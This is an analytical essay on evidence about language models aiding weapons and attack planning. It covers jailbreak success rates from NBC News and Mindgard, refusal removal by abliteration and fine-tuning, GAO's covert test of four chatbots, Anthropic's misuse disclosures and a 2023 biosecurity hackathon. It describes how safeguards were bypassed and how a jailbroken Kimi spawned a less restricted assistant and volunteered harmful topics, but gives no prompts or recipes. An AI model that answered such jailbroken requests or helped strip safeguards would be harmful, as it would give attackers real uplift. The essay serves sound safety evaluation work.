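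In his prepared remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg made a case for Llama 2's safeguards. He listed careful selection of training data, red-teaming, further training, and filters that cloud companies would add to the versions "most people will actually use". Most people may well have used those versions, but an attacker can choose one without the filters. Llama 2 is now far behind current models, so neither the anthrax answer nor Amodei's testimony about models of that time is much evidence of what a 2026 release could add.

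The nonprofit CivAI has given a similar demonstration in Washington, using closed models. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that got Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give what appeared to be instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. Both models were already old when the reporter saw the app in late 2025. CivAI had shown the app about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials.

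The reporter could not confirm that the instructions would work. Google said it couldn't verify them either, because it hadn't been able to review the research. CivAI said independent biologists and virologists had read the output and found the steps "by and large correct". That is a real check, and more than the accounts of the House briefing mention, but the experts' names and assessments are not public. The review also doesn't show that a novice could succeed. In Anthropic's own trials of how much its models could help novices make dangerous pathogens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the company's threshold for concern.

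RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* gives some independent support to CivAI's claim of accuracy. It reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Two were closed, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. If RAND is right, users could get this kind of guidance even from models whose weights had been withheld. Unlike the other two developers, though, Meta cannot withdraw its model.

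CivAI's earlier demonstrations were easier to judge. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a 2025 event in Sacramento where the group cloned the voice and image of a volunteer, California assemblymember Josh Lowenthal. He called the clones "strikingly accurate", and everyone who knew him could check. Hardly anyone in the audience can tell whether a recipe for a virus is accurate, yet that demonstration may feel just as convincing.

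On May 27, 2025, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a more careful presentation to a California Assembly committee. In his slides, he asked whether language models help an attacker with ideas, execution or both. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, Esvelt (2025) gave examples of wrong and misleading answers as well as good ones. He distinguished information that is very hard to find through Google from information that a model merely retrieves. Overall, he judged that models at the time could give most malicious actors only limited help but were improving.

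Esvelt also told the committee about uplift studies and their limits. One, which he identified as an MIT study, had no internet-only group, so it couldn't show what the model added to an internet search. He added that nobody could patch open-weight models as companies had patched closed ones, but that the open-weight models were "less capable for the moment". That qualification is less reassuring now than it was in 2025.

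In his slides, Esvelt said that a model had helped design a new toxin expected to be deadlier than any natural one, using a biological fact he hadn't known. He understandably withheld the details, so the legislators had to take his word for it, and the toxin's strength was a prediction. For much of the rest of the slides, he named studies that the committee's staff could look up. He also forecast substantial uplift within one to three years if progress continued, which people can check against later studies.

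### Why show lawmakers a live model at all

Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said at the September event that "seeing is believing" and that no briefing paper could replace typing the question oneself. This is partly true. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, hadn't known about abliterated models until NCITE showed him one, and Hunter said members were generally surprised that such models existed and were so easy to obtain. The belief that a published model's refusals will protect the public is factually wrong, and a single working counterexample is enough to correct it, without a control group or a comparison with a search engine.

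CivAI's demonstration corrected a mistaken belief about closed models. CivAI's founders told TIME that their app shocked senior congressional staff, because an AI company's lobbyists had assured them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such answers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that government investigators later got usable attack information from four closed chatbots. The NCITE and CivAI demonstrations support opposite conclusions about release, so a lawmaker who sees only one gets half of the comparison.

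An audience's alarm doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are any good. A staffer at the September event called it "a real wake-up call", and he might have said the same if the attack plan had been nonsense. The impression of danger can also grow as people repeat the story. The OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions*, a machine-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the April briefing as an incident with "realized harm", even though members of Congress only saw text on laptops.

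These demonstrations also don't usually show the legitimate uses of unrestricted models. Hunter says that police may use one to simulate terrorist attacks. CBS reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Members who tried only the questions offered at the April briefing would have had no reason to consider such uses.

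Secrecy is harder to object to, because publishing a model's name and answers would let people download the same model or use the answers directly. But presenters can keep both from the public and still let outside specialists see them in confidence. NCITE could also add two laptops to its next event, one with a search engine and one with an older abliterated model. A specialist could grade all the answers beforehand without knowing their sources, and members would see the grades along with the text. This would cost little, and members would at least learn whether the newest model had given a better answer than they could have got without it.

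## Jailbreak success rates in tests by NBC News and Mindgard

Visitors to NCITE's demonstrations each saw only a few answers, too few to tell how often a model complies. NBC News reporters measured this by sending OpenAI's models harmful requests, on subjects from bank fraud to nuclear weapons, using one jailbreak that they kept secret. *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) gives the share of requests that each model answered.

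| Model | Weights | Number of tests | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, counted together | Open | 250 | 97.2% (243) |
| o4-mini | Closed | Not published | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | Not published | 49% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 20 | 0% |

The jailbreak worked on o4-mini, a closed model, almost as often as on the open-weight models in the table, so the results don't show that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak. The reporters also tried it on Meta's Llama, which is open-weight, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Llama refused to answer, as did the closed models Claude, Gemini and Grok. How a model responds to a jailbreak depends on its training and on any filters around it. The results for Llama and gpt-oss have little bearing on the risks of release, because anyone with the weights could remove the refusals, as OpenAI had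 done in its own tests before publishing gpt-oss. Even if the reporters had found a rate of 10% for gpt-oss, an attacker could still have used a copy with the refusals removed.

The 93% for o4-mini is more useful in the debate over release, because it shows how easily a closed model could be jailbroken. In October 2025, an attacker who couldn't download gpt-oss could have put the same question to o4-mini and usually received an answer. Nobody checked whether that answer would have been as good, since the reporters' expert reviewed only answers from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could also reduce the risk from o4-mini by blocking the jailbreak, but it apparently hadn't done so on several of the tested models when the article appeared.

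### How precise the rates are

With 250 tests, the rate for gpt-oss is fairly precise. The usual 95% interval runs from about 94% to 99%. The 20 tests of GPT-5 leave much more room. If a model answers a share *p* of requests, the chance that it refuses 20 in a row is:

(1 − p)²⁰

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. GPT-5's true rate could therefore have been as high as about 14% without making the clean record very surprising (a one-sided 95% bound). To bring the bound below 1%, the reporters would have needed about 300 tests with no answers.

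Small rates matter because an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one answer in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A jailbreak that works on 5% of tries has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20. At GPT-5-mini's rate of 49%, the chance of at least one success in five tries is about 97%, roughly the same as gpt-oss's rate on a single try. Someone willing to ask five times would therefore hardly notice the difference between the two models, although the rate in the table for gpt-oss is about twice that for GPT-5-mini.

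Both formulas assume that the tries are independent, which they may not be. If a model always answers one request in twenty and always refuses the other nineteen, its average rate is also 5%, but repeating a refused request 20 times still yields nothing. Testers can tell these cases apart by sending each request many times and publishing the results for each one instead of only an average.

Repeated jailbreak attempts are also riskier for the user on a closed service. OpenAI told NBC News that it might ban a user who kept asking questions that seemed designed to cause harm. Someone using a downloaded model does not face that risk, but has little reason to keep trying jailbreaks.

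The 20 refusals show that GPT-5 resisted this jailbreak better than GPT-5-mini. If the jailbreak's true success rate on GPT-5 were 49%, the chance of 20 independent refusals would be about one in 700,000. But ChatGPT moved free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so an attacker could reach the weaker model by using up that allowance. Researchers and users had also publicly documented thousands of other jailbreaks, and the 20 tests did not measure how often any of those worked.

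### Willingness and correctness

An attack success rate depends on what testers count as an answer. Some use software that looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success, even if it is evasive or empty. *Fortress*, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Scale AI, is stricter. Experts wrote more than 1,000 harmful requests, and a panel of language models grades each reply against criteria written for that request. The benchmark also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

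Scale AI states that the benchmark measures willingness to comply, and that other tests measure what a model knows. Readers can easily miss this distinction when they see only a headline percentage. The rate also gives every request the same weight, so an answer about defrauding a bank counts as much as one about making a pathogen. It doesn't account for whether the answer about the pathogen is correct.

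Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for the reporters. Individual steps often appeared correct, and some were technically advanced. But the steps seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. Judging by these ten, counting the model's answers greatly overstates how much usable help it gave.

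However, the review covered only ten answers. Even if all ten would have failed, up to about 26% of such answers could still work, by the same calculation as for GPT-5, and that assumes the reporters chose the ten at random. The answers were also obtained with a jailbreak, and may be worse than what the same model would write with its refusals removed. So the review can't set an upper limit on what the weights could provide. It does make some of the coverage that followed less alarming. Abdullahi (2025), in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, wrote that one prompt was enough "to turn a friendly chatbot into a weapons instructor", but the review suggests that the instructions probably don't work.

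Batalis added that chatbots have such information because scientists publish their methods, and that anyone can find it through Google. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, thought access to an endlessly patient expert was still more useful than not having one. Their views conflict less than they seem to, since the same facts can help a person more if someone explains them. The important question is whether follow-up questions would repair the faults that Batalis found. An attacker could ask the model to reconcile steps that don't fit together, but a novice may not notice the problem, and the model may reconcile the steps wrongly. The reporters counted answers to single requests, so their test can't show whether follow-up questions would help.

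### Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi

On September 12, 2026, the security company Mindgard published a jailbreak of two Moonshot AI models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Its reported findings don't include a success rate. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report, Mindgard found in July that it could get both models to ignore their safeguards. The models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations.

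Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, but said Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. CBS News reported in October that Mindgard still hadn't heard back, which conflicts with the BBC's account and may be based on an earlier statement.

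In its email to Mindgard, Moonshot said that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. That claim and Mindgard's result could both be true. A model that refuses 99% of the time has a 63% chance of answering at least once in 100 independent tries, and Moonshot may not have tested against a determined attacker. Mindgard's result shows that specialists could bypass the models' refusals with a week's work, but not how often they would succeed or how long an amateur would need.

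At first, the jailbroken K2.6 would explain how to build a bomb but not how to plan a bombing. Later it produced a second assistant with fewer restrictions, which gave more detailed answers. It also suggested harmful topics that nobody had asked about, which interested Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, more than the jailbreak did. A success rate would miss this behaviour, because testers calculate it from the requests they send. Unprompted suggestions could matter to someone who is angry but has few ideas for causing harm. Still, a model can offer to write a plan for a nuclear weapon without being able to write one that works. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada yeni skandal*, a Turkish news report, notes that Mindgard did not prove that Kimi's answers would work. Mindgard's evidence does support its complaint that the safeguards should have kept the models off these subjects.

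Mindgard appears to have tested Moonshot's hosted service, at least for K3 Swarm. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities by the British and American government testing bodies, gives July 16 as the model's release date, with the weights due by July 27. Mindgard reported its findings on July 27, so it probably tested K3 before anyone outside Moonshot could download it. The evidence for K2.6 is weaker. Mindgard believed that a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on its computing infrastructure and connect to the internet, which sounds like a hosted service.

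If so, the jailbreak provides almost no evidence about the risk of publishing the weights. A test result is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Even if Moonshot's service had withstood Mindgard's attacks for a year, people with the weights could still have removed the model's refusals.

The possibility that attackers could run code on the service is a separate problem, and it may be worse for hosted models. An attacker who takes over a company's machines gets computing power at the company's expense and can launch attacks that seem to come from it, whereas someone who runs a downloaded copy has to supply the machines. If Mindgard is right, Moonshot should fix this, but the problem would need fixing even if Moonshot had never published any weights.

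### Capability before and after refusal removal

To learn about the weights, testers can remove the refusals themselves and measure what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for doing this and applied it to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Ideally, they would have asked realistic questions about weapons and compared the answers with an expert's. They knew of no such set of questions and answers, and publishing one would itself be dangerous. So they measured willingness and knowledge separately:

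- For willingness, they sent each model over 1,000 harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons. A grading program from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreaks, decided whether the model had complied.
- For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The software takes whichever of the four options the model rates most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused.

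Multiplying the two gives an estimate of what they call effective dangerous capability:

Effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions correct × share of harmful requests answered

A model's capability score here is the share of questions it gets right multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is how much that score rises when the model's refusals are removed. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, got 73% of the biology questions right but answered none of the requests about biological weapons, so its score as released was zero. After abliteration, it got 74% right and answered 98% of the requests, so its score, and therefore the safety gap, was 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73.

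Dombrowski and colleagues could not abliterate the largest Llama model with their equipment, but they did remove refusals from all five sizes by further training. Their published biology scores give these results:

| Llama 3 model (parameters) | Knowledge score after removal | Requests answered, before → after | Estimated capability, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
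| 3 billion | 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Capability after removal rises with every increase in model size. The gap mostly rises too, but it dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already answered 18% of the requests as released. The dip doesn't make the model safer, and a developer could narrow the gap by training weaker refusals. The gap is a good measure of how misleading a test of the unmodified model would be, but a decision about release should depend on capability after removal, because that is what an attacker can get.

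The results also show that an attack success rate is a poor predictor of that capability. As released, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the biological requests, about twice as many as Llama 3.3 of the same size. After abliteration, they answered 100% and 99%, and both had a knowledge score of 82%. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, answered 74% of the requests as released, while the largest Llama answered 3%. A regulator who relied on those rates would worry about the Qwen model, which got only 51% of the biology questions right, and overlook the Llama model, which got 85%.

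Greater knowledge explains only part of the rise with size. Further training also removed refusals more completely from the larger models. If the largest Llama had answered only 58% of requests after that training, as the smallest did, its capability would have been 0.49 instead of 0.68. So roughly half of the increase from the smallest model to the largest came from answering a larger share of requests. In the Qwen family, the gap also widened partly because the larger models refused more often to begin with.

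The knowledge score also has weaknesses. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, so a model that knew nothing but answered every request would have an estimated capability of 0.25. Recognising a correct option is also easier than writing a working procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy and may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Like an attack success rate, it doesn't compare the model with a search engine or older models.

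Dombrowski and colleagues checked whether refusal removal damages a model, using 100 harmless trivia questions graded by another language model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 93% as released, 92% after abliteration and 70% after the further training. The same kind of training lowered the largest Llama's score by only 5 points. They note that StrongREJECT had also found some trade-off between compliance and quality. Removing refusals may therefore make a model less capable, but the loss depends on the method, and abliteration caused almost none here. Trivia answers are short, though, so the test could miss damage that appears only in long plans with many dependent steps.

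Training can also remove refusals by accident. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 conversations with only safe replies, the share of biological requests it answered rose from zero to 86%. A hospital or small company that adapts an open-weight model for its own work could remove most of the model's refusals without meaning to, and share the altered model with others.

These models are much smaller than today's largest open-weight releases. Kimi K3, for example, has about seven times as many parameters as the largest Llama in the study. The trend suggests that K3 would have more knowledge once its refusals were removed, but WMDP may not be able to measure how much more, because a model that already answers 85% of the questions correctly has little room to improve.

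## The US government's covert test of four closed chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to turn answers from four closed chatbots (Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT) into workable attack plans. Multiple-choice scores can't measure whether someone could do this. The investigators posed as ordinary users and didn't tell the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, who now plans a hearing on AI safety, requested the work. The findings came out on November 18 in GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated October 16.

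GAO chose these platforms because they were the most used. GAO and its experts settled on two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and didn't disclose which company's chatbot produced which plan. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

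Every platform refused some requests. The investigators got past the refusals with techniques that GAO calls common, and each platform gave them usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO cautioned that the time could differ for other topics and users. It did not publish the prompts or the techniques.

### How GAO checked the plans

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's IT and cybersecurity audits, described one check in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. The investigators showed a chatbot's instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. None of the demonstrations to lawmakers came with a public check this specific, and NBC News' reviewer doubted that the answers she read would work as a whole.

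The plans still contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a chatbot overlooked, and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations". But only those two platforms gave exact dates, according to GAO's results, so the wrong date probably came from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the instructions for the device.

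GAO called the plans "largely viable". It altered some checks for safety reasons and left some instructions untested. It judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. Within those limits, its finding is fairly good evidence that the chatbots' answers were correct and complete enough to use.

### What four tests can establish

Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed on both points.

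If an attempt like GAO's works with probability *p*, the chance of four successes in four attempts is *p*⁴, which is 5% when *p* is about 47%. So an attempt probably works at least 47% of the time, if the four platforms are similar and the attempts are independent. But GAO tested each platform only once, and a single success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5% for that platform.

The random assignment doesn't make a ranking possible either. In a large experiment it evens out the differences between groups, but there are only six ways to divide four platforms between two scenarios. Here, random assignment mainly stopped the investigators from choosing which companies got which task. If one chatbot gave a worse plan than another, it may have had better safeguards or a harder scenario.

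GAO mainly wanted to test the claim that someone could misuse these products. The small number of trials matters less for this claim, because one success would have been enough to show it.

Other tests found closed chatbots vulnerable too. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes a March 2026 study in which researchers from CNN and the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried, which included ChatGPT and Gemini, helped in over half of their responses. The other two helped less often, so companies evidently have some control over how much their chatbots help.

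Hours of conversation may also have helped GAO's investigators. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models. For eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, results for single requests and longer conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points. Most developers publish only scores for single requests, which may be a poor guide to how a model responds when a user keeps talking after a refusal.

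Customers who can fine-tune a closed model have another way to bypass its safeguards. In 2025, FAR.AI found that leading models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could lose their refusals when fine-tuned through the companies' own services.

### The missing comparison with a search engine

Anthropic's more serious objection was that GAO's test had no baseline and therefore didn't measure uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison with ordinary searching would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

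Yet GAO does claim such an advantage in its public summary of the report. It writes that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms put it together "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured the hours, but the weeks or months are an estimate, because they did not time anyone planning the same attack without a chatbot. The estimate may be a good one, since professional investigators know how long research takes, but an experienced investigator with a search engine might also have finished in two days.

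Even if a chatbot saved attackers a lot of time, the effect on harm would be uncertain. A patient attacker who expects to spend months getting materials loses little by spending a few more weeks on research. Someone acting on a sudden grievance might give up, or tell a friend, before finishing the research. Estimating the added harm would require knowing how many attackers there are of each kind and how much time the chatbot saves them.

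The admission that the information wasn't new also limits what GAO's result can show about the chatbots' knowledge. It suggests that the chatbots helped by finding, selecting and combining public material. Open-weight models can do this too, especially with a search tool, but GAO didn't test any.

### Who supplied the details

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The distinction matters because the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That is true, but it leaves unclear how much of a finished plan came from ChatGPT.

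Suppose a chatbot gives 20 details, two of them wrong, and an investigator corrects both errors from another source. The finished plan is viable, but a novice who followed the chatbot's version might have failed. The test showed what experienced people could produce with a chatbot and other sources. To measure the chatbot's contribution, GAO would have to know what the same people could have produced without it. GAO would also have to test novices to find out how much the chatbot would help them.

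OpenAI's own review also shows how hard it is to judge a plan one response at a time. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. Walsh said that GAO had sent more than 300 prompts to one company, which he didn't name. The company told him that a third had produced benign answers, a third refusals, and the rest redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh described this as "almost showing off their safeguards."

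Still, GAO got information it considered usable. Either a few bad responses were enough, or answers that each looked harmless were useful in combination. A 1% success rate per request would make the chatbot look almost perfectly safe, even though the one attempt to assemble a plan had worked.

### OpenAI's replay and the value of patches

OpenAI also sent the requests behind those 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. It reported, without outside verification, that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that the model refused the requests behind the three responses that had fallen short.

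Even if the results are accurate, a replay is an easier test than a new attack. When ChatGPT refused a request, GAO's investigators tried something else, so their later requests depended on its earlier answers. They would have adapted to Astra's refusals too. The replay therefore shows that Astra resists a fixed list of old requests, but not that it would resist the same investigators for another 12 hours. GAO could check this by repeating its original test on Astra.

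The other companies also said they had improved their products since the spring. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and potentially use them to strengthen its safeguards, according to a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The request is sensible because a company has to learn how an attack worked before it can block it, which is a weakness of patching. GAO's reasons for keeping its methods from the public don't apply to the companies whose products it tested.

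CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test and improve the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, access to its internal monitoring models, and test models without guardrails. The work focused on preventing biological misuse. GAO still got usable attack information out of ChatGPT the following spring, though its scenarios weren't biological.

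Patching can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. If a company blocks each publicly known jailbreak within a week, an attacker has to find a new one or act quickly. But an earlier GAO briefing cites researchers who said they got around a new system's safeguards one day after its release. A patch's value depends on how long it takes to find the next jailbreak. GAO's test could have helped measure this if its investigators had retested the chatbots after the companies made their changes.

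### How much of the misuse the companies noticed

GAO's test gives only partial evidence about detection. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. In all three cases, the investigators had already obtained what they needed.

A late suspension may still be useful, because someone with a plan must then get materials and prepare, and a company that has noticed the conversation can tell the police. Hassan has called for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. GAO's investigators stopped once they had the information, so the test couldn't show whether a report to the police would have come in time. The investigators also had no reason to fear arrest, whereas a real attacker might have given up after the first refusal or never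 have typed the question into an account linked to a credit card.

SpaceXAI moderates users differently according to their risk, and it said the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. GAO may therefore have faced less moderation on Grok than some attackers would. But an attacker can also pay for an account or use somebody else's.

### Anthropic's disclosure of biological misuse

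Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives a better picture of what monitoring can catch. It was the company's third such report since March 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company banned their accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

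One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic then linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The company also found that the request had come through an intermediary platform that used US infrastructure to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. It learned about the institute and the platform only because it could investigate the accounts behind the request.

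In another case, a scientist outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. Filters kept the scientist from using Anthropic's more capable models. This may have limited the help, but the scientist still got help from weaker Claude models.

Monitoring may work better against long projects like this one than against the plans GAO obtained in less than 12 hours. If a scientist returns every day for weeks, the company has more chances to notice and more time to act. Research on pathogens usually takes longer than planning a bombing, so monitoring could be more valuable against biological misuse than GAO's test suggests.

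Anthropic's cases don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many users the company missed. The company says in Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that it found about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity, though it again couldn't be certain of anyone's intent. Some of these may have been ordinary vaccine research. Anthropic sells closed models and was planning to go public that autumn, so it had reasons to publicise its successes.

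The report is more convincing about the failures, since the company gains little by admitting them. After the bans in the chikungunya case, the operator of the intermediary platform used new identities to restore its access. The platform also sent prompts that Claude rejected to other models with more permissive safeguards. Gomes's argument that restrictions push people to other tools lacked evidence about attackers, and this case provides a little of that evidence. It doesn't show that the other models' answers were as good as Claude's would have been.

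Anthropic also shared its findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought it appropriate, which no developer could have done for a model running on the institute's own computers.

### What follows for open weights

GAO's test confirms that withholding a model's weights does not eliminate the risk, but how much the risk still differs between open and closed models depends heavily on detection.

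In the earlier invented example, 200 attackers a year succeed 1% of the time without AI and 2.5% of the time with a new model. Suppose the model stays closed, 90% of the attackers jailbreak it, and the other 10% go ahead without AI. Also suppose the company detects some of the jailbreakers early enough for the police to stop them.

| Share of jailbreakers stopped in time (invented figures) | Successes a year with the model closed | Successes added by publishing the weights |
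|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 2.55 |

With the weights published, five attacks succeed. If the company goes from stopping none of the jailbreakers to stopping a fifth of them, the added risk quadruples, even though its safeguards are no harder to get past. GAO's four successes suggest that the 90% could be realistic for persistent and capable users, but they are very little evidence about which row of the table is most accurate.

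The example assumes that attackers have no other model to use. If an older open-weight model with its safeguards removed is nearly as good, careful attackers will choose it over a service that might report them, and monitoring will catch mostly careless ones. That is still useful, since there may be many of them.

Homeland Security News Wire compares a chatbot's safeguards to a first lock, whose weakness matters less if the defences behind it are strong. Police work and controls on explosive materials would hinder an attacker whether the plan came from a closed chatbot or a downloaded model. Better controls would therefore lower the risk from both, including the number of successful attacks that publishing the weights could add.

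The advantage of a closed model also shrinks with time. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, some had probably caught up with the chatbots from GAO's spring test by the time its report appeared in November. The companies' patches since then protect only their own services, and someone can still ask an open-weight model of similar ability with its safeguards stripped out. GAO could measure how much this matters by giving the same scenarios to three groups of investigators, one with a patched closed chatbot, one with a stripped open-weight model and one with only a search engine.

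## Studies of what people can do with a model, from a 2023 hackathon to a 2026 laboratory trial

Before GAO, a 2023 hackathon at MIT also lacked a group that had only a search engine, and researchers argued over the omission that year. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pretend to be bioterrorists and work out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The organisers picked this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, which makes it an unlikely choice for a real attacker.

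Each participant spent one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2. One was Meta's ordinary chat model with 70 billion parameters, then the largest open-weight language model. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to ignore its safety training, for about $200. Participants had to say openly that they meant to kill people, which a real attacker wouldn't do. Gopal and colleagues required this to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, because even Llama 2's safeguards could detect a request from a self-declared terrorist.

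Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The ordinary model almost always refused them, and the modified one nearly always tried to help. The organisers then compared the conversations with a private checklist of the key information needed for several routes to the virus. Nobody collected everything needed for any route, though one person came very close. Where participants had missed an item, the organisers questioned the modified model themselves and found that it could supply the item if asked the right question. They estimated that it could guide someone through the easiest route in 30 minutes if that person could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which a novice usually can't do.

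Gopal and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish. But they concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were. The hackathon supports their claim about safeguards, since a cheap modification turned refusals into attempts to help. Their claim about future models is a forecast that may well be right, but a hackathon with 17 people using Llama 2 couldn't test it.

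### The dispute over the missing control group

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) objected that the hackathon had no control group doing the same task without the model, which would have shown what difference the model made. 1a3orn argued that evidence against open models should show both that the model gives people information they couldn't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of this information is what stops them from making a weapon. With nuclear weapons, for example, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium rather than understanding the physics.

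The hackathon couldn't show that the model gave people anything they couldn't have found without it. The organisers had drawn up their checklist from public online resources and scientific papers. Participants could also search the web, and they used answers from each model to decide what to ask next. One even used the modified model's advice to jailbreak the ordinary one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that participants had found 60% of the checklist on average. That would be alarming if people with only a search engine found 20%, but reassuring if they found 65%. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies for evidence of marginal risk, and this was the one on biological weapons in which they found none.

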